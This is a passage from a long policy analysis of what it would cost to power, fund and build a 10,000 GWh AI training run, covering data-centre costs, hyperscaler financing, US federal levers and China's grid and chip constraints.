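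The site would still be valuable after the run, so a government can estimate the cost of the run alone by counting only the time it uses the equipment. Epoch AI did this for Grok 4 using the rental price of an H100 (about $2 an hour), and again using the chips' loss of value plus electricity. Both methods gave $490 million. At the same cost per gigawatt-hour, a 10,000 GWh run would cost about $16 billion. The length of the run hardly affects this cost, because a shorter run uses more chips for less time.

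Epoch AI's newer cost model gives a somewhat lower figure. In that model, a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity and the cost of replacing the servers over time. On the model's assumptions, such a site uses about 7,100 GWh a year, so 10,000 GWh would cost $12 billion. That total rises to $18 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $10 billion if they last seven.

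These prices leave out the experiments before the final run. If final training took 9.6% of research computing, as it did at OpenAI, a $16 billion run would be part of a programme costing about $165 billion. That strengthens the case for the bigger site, which could supply the programme's roughly 100,000 GWh in under three years if it kept running at the same load after the 100 days.

### Checking the cost of a gigawatt

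The research firm Bernstein estimated the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $35 billion, while Nvidia put it at $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure probably reflected future chips, which will cost more per rack.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's $44 billion is per gigawatt of IT power, which works out to about $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power, close to Bernstein's figure. Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle is similar, at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. As another check, Bernstein puts the cost of a rack at $5.9 million, including the building and power equipment. The 100-day run needs about 28,000 racks of 72 chips, which would cost $167 billion at that price.

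Deals from 2026 suggest that $44 billion per gigawatt is still about right. Anthropic's suppliers borrowed $34.5 billion to buy a little over 1 GW of TPU systems and $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres. These work out to about $45 billion per gigawatt in total, though the loans may not cover the full cost. If Nvidia's upper figure of $60 billion per gigawatt applies to the next generation of chips, the 100-day site would cost about $250 billion, but it would also do more training with the same energy.

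Cheaper construction would lower the total cost only a little. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction in China at about $6 million per megawatt, half of what Epoch AI assumed for its 10 GW American design. That would save $6 billion per gigawatt, which is only about 14% of the total because most of the money goes on computing hardware.

### Why the electricity can still decide the schedule

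Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. Nearly all the rest is due whether or not the chips are running. At a site for the 100-day run, those other costs come to about $90 million a day, and electricity to about $8 million.

If the power arrived a month late, the idle site would cost $2.7 billion, more than three times the electricity bill for the whole run. A government with its chips already installed should therefore be willing to pay double for electricity if that started the run more than nine days sooner. This helps explain why xAI installed gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

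But money can't remove some delays, such as the waits for transformers and grid connections. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer said at the time that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

### What companies spend, and whether they can keep borrowing

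Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, mostly for AI and cloud computing. The site for a 100-day run would cost about a quarter of that, less than the $220 billion Amazon alone plans to spend. The site for a year-long run would cost about as much as Google invested in the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

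Their own businesses no longer bring in enough cash to pay for this growth. Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. The four largest companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion a year earlier.

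The companies are raising the difference from investors. Google's parent, Alphabet, recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Investors are getting more nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, though slow growth in its search business also worried them.

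Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at how Anthropic expanded with much less cash. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in American computing. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of loans for the project. Investors agreed to much of this lending in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

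To finance the chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold, and it covers most of what investors are still owed. This promise applies to $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in loans. Most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest. The unprotected lenders, who are also last in line for repayment, wanted 8.5%. Google gives similar support to the loans for the data centres.

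Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at leading AI companies. Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That is nearly five times what the 100-day run needs, but they have closed only the first deal, for about 1 GW.

The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from three smaller cloud companies, instead calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, which could require almost $7 trillion. Both views could be right, because investors might pay for a few more gigawatts but not for 156. Smaller companies also find it harder to borrow than Anthropic, which has the backing of Broadcom and Google. The Anthropic deals are the more relevant evidence for a single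 run of 10,000 GWh.

A government with good credit could do the same without a company's guarantee, by signing a long lease and letting investors buy the chips. It could also borrow directly, which would usually be cheaper. Even the safest part of the Anthropic loan pays one percentage point more than US government debt, which on $180 billion is an extra $1.8 billion a year. A government that lenders don't trust would need a guarantor, and suppliers are unlikely to take on that role.

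### Which governments could pay

Investment in data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Private companies paid for most of it, so a government that spent the same share of GDP on a single project would be making a very serious commitment. The table limits spending to 1.4% of GDP a year and gives examples based on each economy's size in 2025. The cost could reasonably be spread over four years at most, because the chips would be well out of date by then.

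| Source of the money | Year-long run, $50 billion | 100-day run, $180 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year's budget | United States, China, Germany, Japan, India, United Kingdom | United States, China |
| Four years' budgets | France, Italy, Russia, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Saudi Arabia | Germany, Japan, India, United Kingdom, France |
| A sovereign wealth fund | United Arab Emirates, Norway | United Arab Emirates, Norway, perhaps Saudi Arabia |
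| Could not pay | Iran, North Korea, Chile, Iceland | Russia, South Korea, Iran, North Korea, Chile, Iceland |

Some countries narrowly miss the limit for the 100-day site. Russia and Italy could pay for it over four years by spending about 1.8% of GDP a year, while South Korea would need to spend about 2.4%. The GDP limit overstates what India could afford, because its government collects a much smaller share of GDP in tax than the German or British governments do.

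Ranking states by defence budget gives a similar order. The United States spent about $1 trillion on defence in 2024, and China spent roughly $310 billion by outside estimates. Germany, India, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each spent $80–90 billion. For any of those four, the 100-day site would cost about as much as two years of military spending, and the year-long site would cost more than half a year's spending. In today's money, both sites would cost more than the Manhattan Project and less than the Apollo programme.

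Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, let a few small countries pay far more than their budgets would allow. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, so $180 billion would be 9% of it. But Norway's fiscal rule limits withdrawals to an average of about 3% a year, and most of that already pays for public services. The fund also invests only abroad. Parliament would have to change the rules or cut other spending, whereas the rulers of the Gulf states can redirect their funds more easily.

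Renting the chips would make the run affordable to many more governments. It would cost about $16 billion, which every country in the table's first two rows could pay within a year while staying under the 1.4% limit. But a government would have to find an owner with enough chips who was willing to move other customers off them, and that owner would probably charge much more than the usual rent.

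## The United States

The United States has enough electricity, chips and money for a 10,000 GWh run. No single American site could finish one in 100 days, but the five largest data centres could do it together in 94 days if they were linked. Companies own all five, and the federal government has not asked them for a run like this. So far, it has mostly helped companies build faster.

### How large a national project could be

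In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assume that the government pools private companies' computing and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project reached 0.4%, equal to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo programme reached 0.8%, or $244 billion.

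They estimate the size of the run in two ways:

- Budget: the government spends Apollo's share for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year. That pays for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- Trend: Nvidia's sales to American customers keep growing as they have been. The country then has about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

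Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two and looks about right. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 27 million H100s would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy half as much compute as Apollo's, or about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still nearly twice what B200 chips could perform in 8-bit arithmetic with 10,000 GWh.

The 10,000 GWh run is a much smaller undertaking. A new site for the 100-day version would cost about $180 billion, which is nine months of spending at Apollo's rate or 18 months at the Manhattan Project's.

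### The missing gigawatts

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, or about 17,800 GWh over 100 days. The figure is almost certainly too low, because they seem to have multiplied the power by the chips' 40% utilisation. A chip at 40% utilisation still draws most of its full power.

Their notes give enough detail to check this. They assume that a server with eight H100s uses 10,200 watts, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 38 GW. They also assume that chips become 40% more efficient each year. Efficiency gains alone would reduce 38 GW to 7.4 GW only if the average chip were five times as efficient as an H100, which would take nearly five years. With the separate 40% factor included, the average chip has to be only twice as efficient. That takes about two years, which is consistent with buying the chips between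 2025 and 2027.

Without the factor, the project needs 18.5 GW. Power use at real sites supports this higher number. Colossus 2 uses 1,246 MW of IT power for 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and at that ratio 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 GW before cooling. Chips in 2027 should need somewhat less power for the same computing capacity.

At 18.5 GW, a 100-day run would use about 44,000 GWh, or 33,000 GWh if the average load is three quarters of the peak. The national project would therefore use three to four times as much energy as the 10,000 GWh run, rather than less than twice as much.

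The correction also weakens the argument that power would not hold the project back. Berg and Ho point out that developers planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. That is more than the 7.4 GW they thought the project needed, but less than half of the corrected 18.5 GW. They also suggest expanding a site already under way, such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, with power from nearby plants. For a 7.4 GW site, they estimate this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. For 18.5 GW, it would take about 10% or 29%.

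Their argument still holds for a 10,000 GWh run. The run's peak of 5.6 GW is well within the 8.8 GW, and on their figures for planned capacity, expanding either site to that size would take only 1–2% of the state's generation.

Gas power has turned out to be much more expensive than expected. The original estimate for the power plants was about $8 billion, or roughly $1 billion per gigawatt. The federal site at Portsmouth, Ohio, has a budget of $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW, or $3.6 billion per gigawatt. At that price, plants for the 100-day run would cost about $20 billion, which is still only about a ninth of the cost of the data centre.

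### What companies had built by late 2026

| | National project, end of 2027 | Largest American site, late 2026 | Five largest sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 27 million | 1.5 million | 4.9 million |
| Power | 7.4 GW as published, 18.5 GW as corrected | 1.2 GW (IT power) | 4.4 GW (IT power) |
| Largest run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra, site unknown) | – |

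The forecast for chips has held up very well. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, customers worldwide bought around 28 million H100-equivalents in the year to September 2026 alone. Spending has also passed both historical benchmarks without a national project, reaching 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026.

But companies have spread the chips over many sites and use them for many jobs. The largest known run is about 1/200 the size of the one that Berg and Ho describe, which they never predicted companies would do on their own. They estimate that pooling the country's computing would by itself give the largest project four to five times the computing it would otherwise have. A government would gain more from pooling than from adding its own money, since the companies already spend more than the Apollo program did.

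The analysis leaves out some serious problems, several of which Berg and Ho acknowledge. A crisis over Taiwan that persuaded Congress to pay for a national project might also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and more money does not shorten that work much. A 10,000 GWh run would have the same problem to a lesser degree. On B200 chips, it would still be about 17 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run in 16-bit arithmetic, or 34 times in 8-bit.

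### Spare capacity on the grid

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much constant new load the existing American grid could serve if the new customers cut back at times of strain. It looked for the largest new load that would keep total demand below the peak that planners already prepare for, using 22 regional systems that together serve 95% of the country's peak load.

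| Energy the new loads give up each year | Equivalent time at full power | New load the grid could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW |

The interruptions would average 1.7 hours at the lowest level. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the new loads could keep at least half of their power. Because most of the cuts would be partial, they would fall in more than 22 hours of the year.

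For a training run, accepting these cuts would cost far less than waiting for power. Even if all 22 hours fell within the 100 days, the idle equipment would cost the owner about $80 million, while waiting an extra month for power would cost $2.7 billion. Five regions could each meet the run's whole 5.6 GW peak at the lowest level of cuts: PJM (which manages the grid in parts of 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey), MISO and SPP in the middle of the country, ERCOT in Texas, and the Southern Company's territory in the Southeast.

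Norris and colleagues did not account for the limits of transmission lines or the time power stations need to start up and change their output. A region with 13 GW to spare may have no substation that can deliver 5 GW. The finding is therefore more useful for a run split across many sites than for a single campus.

Other customers want the same capacity. Norris and colleagues cite a forecast that data centres could add as much as 65 GW of demand through 2029, which would use up most of the 76 GW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation expects peak summer demand to rise by 224 GW, or 24%, over ten years, according to Utility Dive. A government that wanted the spare capacity would do better to claim it soon.

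Some companies already accept interruptions. The Nicholas Institute reports that Google has agreed, in deals with the Tennessee Valley Authority and Indiana Michigan Power, to reduce its data centres' demand when the grid is strained. Forcing others to do so has proved harder. PJM wanted the authority to cut off large new customers that did not bring matching generation. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales between states, rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

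### Queues for connections and equipment

Norris and colleagues found that some utilities told customers to expect to wait seven to ten years for a large connection. Those are the worst cases, but ordinary waits are also too long for anyone who wants to train a model in 2028. Delivery times for transformers grew from less than a year in 2020 to between two and five years in 2024, and their prices rose by 80%. High-voltage circuit breakers took nearly three years to arrive.

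New transmission lines take even longer. Anthropic's policy paper *Build AI in America* (2025) says that new projects have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, largely because each state has to approve its part of the route. The country built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014.

On-site gas turbines avoid much of this, so the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended them as the quickest route to very large clusters. But developers are now planning far more gas plants than they usually build. The Portsmouth campus alone needs 9.2 GW, more than the 8.8 GW of new gas capacity that Berg and Ho counted for the whole country in 2027. At 8.8 GW a year, building the 177 GW of gas plants that developers have proposed for data centres would take about 20 years. Manufacturers can expand, but a government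 that orders turbines now will compete with all these projects.

Regulators are trying to shorten the queues. In June 2026 FERC ordered the regional grid operators to fix their rules for connecting data centres. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the order stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to find their own, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

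Five grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM offered to study requests from large customers and new power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be much shorter than the present wait. But the review only determines what equipment a connection needs, and somebody then has to buy and build it.

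### Whether 5 GW sites will exist by 2028

In July 2025 Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It thought several companies would do the same, so that frontier training in the United States would need 20–25 GW by 2028, and AI as a whole at least 50 GW. A 5 GW site running for 100 days at three quarters of its peak uses 9,000 GWh, so Anthropic was forecasting a run close to 10,000 GWh with no government involved.

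A 5 GW site now looks unlikely for 2028. Anthropic warned that such a site would need its permits by the end of 2026, because construction takes up to two years. As of the end of 2026, the largest site with a projected date in Epoch AI's directory is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should have about 2.3 GW of IT power in May 2028. Anthropic's need for a 5 GW site is also less obvious now, because most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Institute for Progress expected the largest clusters to reach 5 GW by 2030, which still seems achievable.

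Local opposition is one cause of delay. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that officials are turning to federal land partly to overcome growing local resistance. It is hard to tell how many gigawatts this resistance has stopped, but the administration evidently considers it serious enough to work around.

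### What the federal government can do

| Lever | What it could do for the run | Use for AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Provide a site without local zoning | In use: one campus under construction, others planned |
| Priority orders | Move the government to the front of the queue for equipment or computing | No known order for a training run |
| Federal money for factories | Increase the supply of transformers and other equipment | Authorised in April 2026, with no projects named |
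| Federal approval of power lines | Replace slow state approvals | Proposed |
| Genesis Mission | Provide public computers and researchers | In use, for science |
| Shares in AI companies | Give the government a say in how they use their chips | Proposed |
| A contract for the run | Buy the computing from its owners | No known contract on this scale |

#### Federal land

In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, and the Trump administration has continued the policy. The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites that year. Many once served the nuclear weapons programme, so they have plenty of land and often strong grid connections. The main advantage, as Anthropic explains, is that a project on federal land doesn't need state or local land-use permits. It needs a federal environmental review instead, which the government can speed up itself.

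The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans a 10 GW data centre there with 10 GW of new generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The builders broke ground in March 2026. If the campus reaches its full size, the 100-day run would use a little over half of it. At the pace of Colossus 2, which added nearly 100 MW of IT power a month, Portsmouth would take three and a half years, until late 2029, to reach the 4.2 GW the run needs.

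Two smaller projects could power longer runs. Private investors plan to spend more than $100 billion on a 1.8 GW campus with 2 GW of gas generation at Paducah in Kentucky, another former enrichment plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). At three quarters of full load, the campus could use 10,000 GWh in about ten months, but its builders don't expect to finish it until 2031. The government has picked a contractor to negotiate a lease for a data centre with 2 GW of its own generation at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

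Federal land does not remove every obstacle. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power contract for Paducah. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department promoted two sites in 2025 and asked companies to submit plans, but by August 2026 it was no longer accepting proposals, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

#### The Defense Production Act

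The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains two relevant powers that the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president. Title I lets the government require companies to fill certain orders first for the sake of national defence. Title III lets it fund expanded production through purchases, advance commitments or loans.

Title I would help a training run sooner than Title III would. A Title I order could get the government a transformer or turbine that a manufacturer was about to deliver to somebody else. The order adds nothing to the supply, so another project has to wait. The Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating to get materials. Title III can increase the supply, but a new factory takes years to build.

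The government has prepared to use both Title I and Title III of the Defense Production Act for energy. In March 2026 President Trump gave the Department of Energy authority over Title I contracts for energy needs. In April he issued five findings under Title III. One of them, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), calls transformers, power lines and substations essential to national defence and says that American industry can't supply them in time without help. Another covers large energy projects in general, including site preparation and permits. Neither mentions AI, but the finding on coal refers to AI's demand for power, according to Mondaq.

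Funding is the weak point. ENR, an engineering magazine, notes that the findings came with no projects, budgets or timelines. Congress had provided $1 billion for the Act as a whole, and the government may already have committed part of it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, most of which would need a special budget bill. The full request is a sixth of what a new site for the 100-day run would cost.

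In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Act to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Requiring a company to hand over a data centre would go much further. Title I covers services as well as goods, so the government could try to use a priority order for computing to make a cloud company serve it before other customers. The company would probably challenge this in court, especially if the order took up a whole site for months.

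Berg and Ho go further, saying the Act would let the government requisition power for the run. That seems too strong, because Congress let the Act's original requisitioning powers lapse in 1953. The Act also gives the government little control over TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The government could put its order ahead of those from Nvidia's other customers, but it couldn't get chips faster than TSMC makes them.

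#### Federal power lines

Anthropic points to less familiar federal powers over transmission. Under a 2005 energy law, the Department of Energy can become a partner in a private power line and approve it in place of state regulators. That law applies only in the territories of two federal power agencies in the West and Southwest, but a 2021 infrastructure law gives the department similar powers. Anthropic suggests using these powers to build short lines of a few dozen miles to AI sites. At Portsmouth, the developers are taking the usual approach and paying the local utility $4.2 billion for new lines.

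### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to an American national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies were involved and federal commitments had passed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The programme covers subjects such as childhood cancer, new materials, fusion and nuclear weapons components, but its published goals do not include training a frontier model.

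Its budget and computers are also far too small. The $5 billion is about 4% of what the US would spend in one year at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and less than a third of the $16 billion cost of using existing equipment for the run. Lux and Equinox, two of the programme's first supercomputers, have about 10,000 AI chips each, while the 100-day run needs about 2 million. President Trump asked Congress for another $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, which would help build more AI supercomputers, but the House has signalled it won't provide the money, the Institute for Progress reports.

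The administration doesn't seem to want a larger role. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, has said the government will not design or build the biggest machines, according to GovCIO Media. Companies are building the Genesis computers in partnership with the national laboratories, and other companies have promised the programme computing time and access to their models.

### Who could order the run

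In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It has 120 days to do its work. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a group divided between officials who want some oversight of AI companies and others who worry that oversight would slow the companies down. The government's reviews of new models are still voluntary. None of this suggests that Washington is about to take over the companies' computing.

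The US government has ways to put pressure on AI companies. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the task force, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against those that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government also owns shares in 40 companies. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* reported in June 2026 that it could take stakes in leading AI developers too. But a minority stake would not normally let the government decide what a data centre computes.

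A contract reserving part of Portsmouth for the government before it opens would be simpler than any of these. As the landlord, the government is in a good position to ask for one. So far the Department of Energy says only that the campus "could have dedicated support" for research and national security, which doesn't guarantee the government any share of the computing.

If the government didn't want to wait until 2029, it could buy out Colossus 2, which has enough chips to finish the run in about 11 months and already has power for most of its load. It would need perhaps $16 billion, plus whatever SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor demanded for giving up their largest shared site for nearly a year.

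## China

China could supply 10,000 GWh more easily than any other country, and its government controls the grid more directly than the US government does. Its weakness is its supply of chips. A year-long run on Chinese hardware might be possible from 2027 if the government took over a large share of the chips that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, has made since 2025. A 100-day run would need more chips than Huawei made in 2025 and 2026 together.

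### Electricity and firm power

China used 8,944 TWh of electricity in the first ten months of 2026, 3.7% more than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration's (国家能源局) *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects about 10,800 TWh for the whole year, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). In August, the country used 10,000 GWh about every seven hours.

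China had 4.16 TW of generating capacity at the end of October, 10.9% more than a year earlier. Solar made up 1.33 TW and wind 0.71 TW, according to the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026). Power companies added 250 GW in the first nine months of the year, 170 GW of it wind and solar (林, *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉*, 2026).

Much less of the new capacity is firm. In February the council forecast that companies would add more than 400 GW in 2026, but that this would provide only about 100 GW of effective capacity (廖, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*), roughly the same as the growth in peak demand. The council has since lowered its forecast for total additions to a little over 350 GW.

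Excluding wind and solar, China has about 2.12 TW of generating capacity. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) forecasts peak demand of 1.57–1.63 TW. That suggests a reserve margin (spare capacity as a share of peak demand) of 30–35%. This is a rough, unofficial estimate, and the real margin is smaller because some plants are always under repair and rivers run low in winter.

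Coal plants provide most of the spare capacity. They generated 49.1% of China's electricity in the first nine months of 2026, according to 国家能源局 (2026), but ran at only about 43% of their capacity, leaving more than 700 GW idle on average. Operators need much of that idle capacity to meet peaks in demand and to cover for plants under repair, but the 100-day run would use only about 0.6% of it. Coal generation in July was 4.0% lower than a year earlier. Even at the year's average monthly output, a 4.0% fall is about 17 TWh, more than the 10 TWh the whole run would use.

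China's batteries could hold 435 GWh at the end of September, more than six times what a solar-powered 100-day run would need each night. The council still expects tight supply in some places at peak hours if the winter is very cold or fuel runs short. A government would have to avoid those places but would have plenty of others.

### Long-distance lines and western data centres

Much of China's coal, wind and sunshine is in the north and west, while most of its people and factories are in the east. The country connects these regions with very high-voltage lines. The energy a line loses as heat grows with the square of its current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the losses by three quarters. The longest lines use direct current, which loses less over long distances than alternating current but needs an expensive converter station at each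 end.

China has 25 direct-current lines of this kind in operation, with a combined capacity of more than 340 GW, according to *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (王, 2026). That averages almost 14 GW per line, more than the 8–12 GW such lines usually carry, so the total may include other west-to-east lines. Even an 8 GW line could carry the 5.6 GW peak of the 100-day run.

The Eastern Data, Western Computing programme moves computers closer to the electricity supply. This suits training well because no users are waiting for a response, so the cluster can be thousands of kilometres away from them. Data centres in Gui'an, one of the programme's main hubs in the south-western province of Guizhou, used 3.37 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, according to 央视网's *从前10个月全社会用电量“增”透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026). That is an average of 0.46 GW. At this rate, the whole hub would need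 about two and a half years to use 10,000 GWh.

Nationally, internet data services used 9.9 TWh in October, almost exactly as much as the run would. The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 TWh a year by 2030, or about 6% of China's electricity, with annual use growing by more than 100 TWh each year until then. China's planners are therefore preparing to add at least ten times the run's energy every year. The forecast seems to cover more than internet data services, whose use grew by only about 26 TWh in ten months.

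The government also encourages developers to build private lines from wind and solar farms to nearby data centres. By the end of September, 24 provinces had issued rules for such lines, but local governments had approved only 12 projects for computing. These lines do not provide firm power on their own.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how far China's sites are behind the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that in early November 2026 it had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, and had cost $6.4 billion. Horinger then had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and less than 6% by the end of the month, after Colossus 2 had expanded.

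Dividing 10,000 GWh by 170 MW gives 58,800 hours, so the run would take Horinger about 6.7 years. The site is growing, but slowly:

| Date | Change | IT power | Time to use 10,000 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | – | – |
| June 2025 | First building opens | 42 MW | 27 years |
| May 2026 | Second building opens | 87 MW | 13 years |
| August 2026 | Third building opens | 170 MW | 6.7 years |
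| December 2026 (forecast) | Fourth building opens | 216 MW | 5.3 years |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Fifth building opens | 351 MW | 3.3 years |

Epoch AI dated the openings from satellite images, in which moving fans leave coloured streaks. The number of chips is less certain, partly because Epoch AI assumes that companies use the same share of rack space in these buildings as in the surrounding development zone, reportedly about 76%. One report says the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed this.

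Horinger has about 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but less than 6% of its computing capacity, so it gets only 40% as much computing from each megawatt. It also cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what a site like Colossus 2 would cost at Epoch AI's usual price of $44 billion per gigawatt.

### Z.ai's reported gigawatt

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, had finished building a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips. If the full 1 GW went to IT equipment and every chip worked on one run, the site could use 10,000 GWh in about 14 months.

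The site is only partly in operation, and Z.ai has built or is running several other clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) summarises the same report, so it is not separate evidence. Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026) also relies on unnamed people, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions.

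None of these reports gives the location, chip type, total number of chips or current power use. They don't specify whether 1 GW is the IT power, the facility power or the capacity of the grid connection. Epoch AI's directory had no site close to this size outside the United States in November, although a site that large should be visible from space.

Chip supply is another reason for doubt. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, 1 GW would power about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei will produce in 2026. A cluster of 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips draws only about 15 MW, so even ten such clusters would draw about 150 MW. Z.ai may well have a building and a power supply for 1 GW, but it probably has enough chips to use only a small part of it.

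### Why China is short of chips

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, another Chinese company, makes a growing share of them. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to remain through 2030.

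SMIC also discards a larger share of its chips than TSMC does. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate that less than 50% of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's for comparable processes.

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. In late 2024, just before new American controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory manufacturer, CXMT, has only begun to make this type of memory in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei depends on other sources:

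| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
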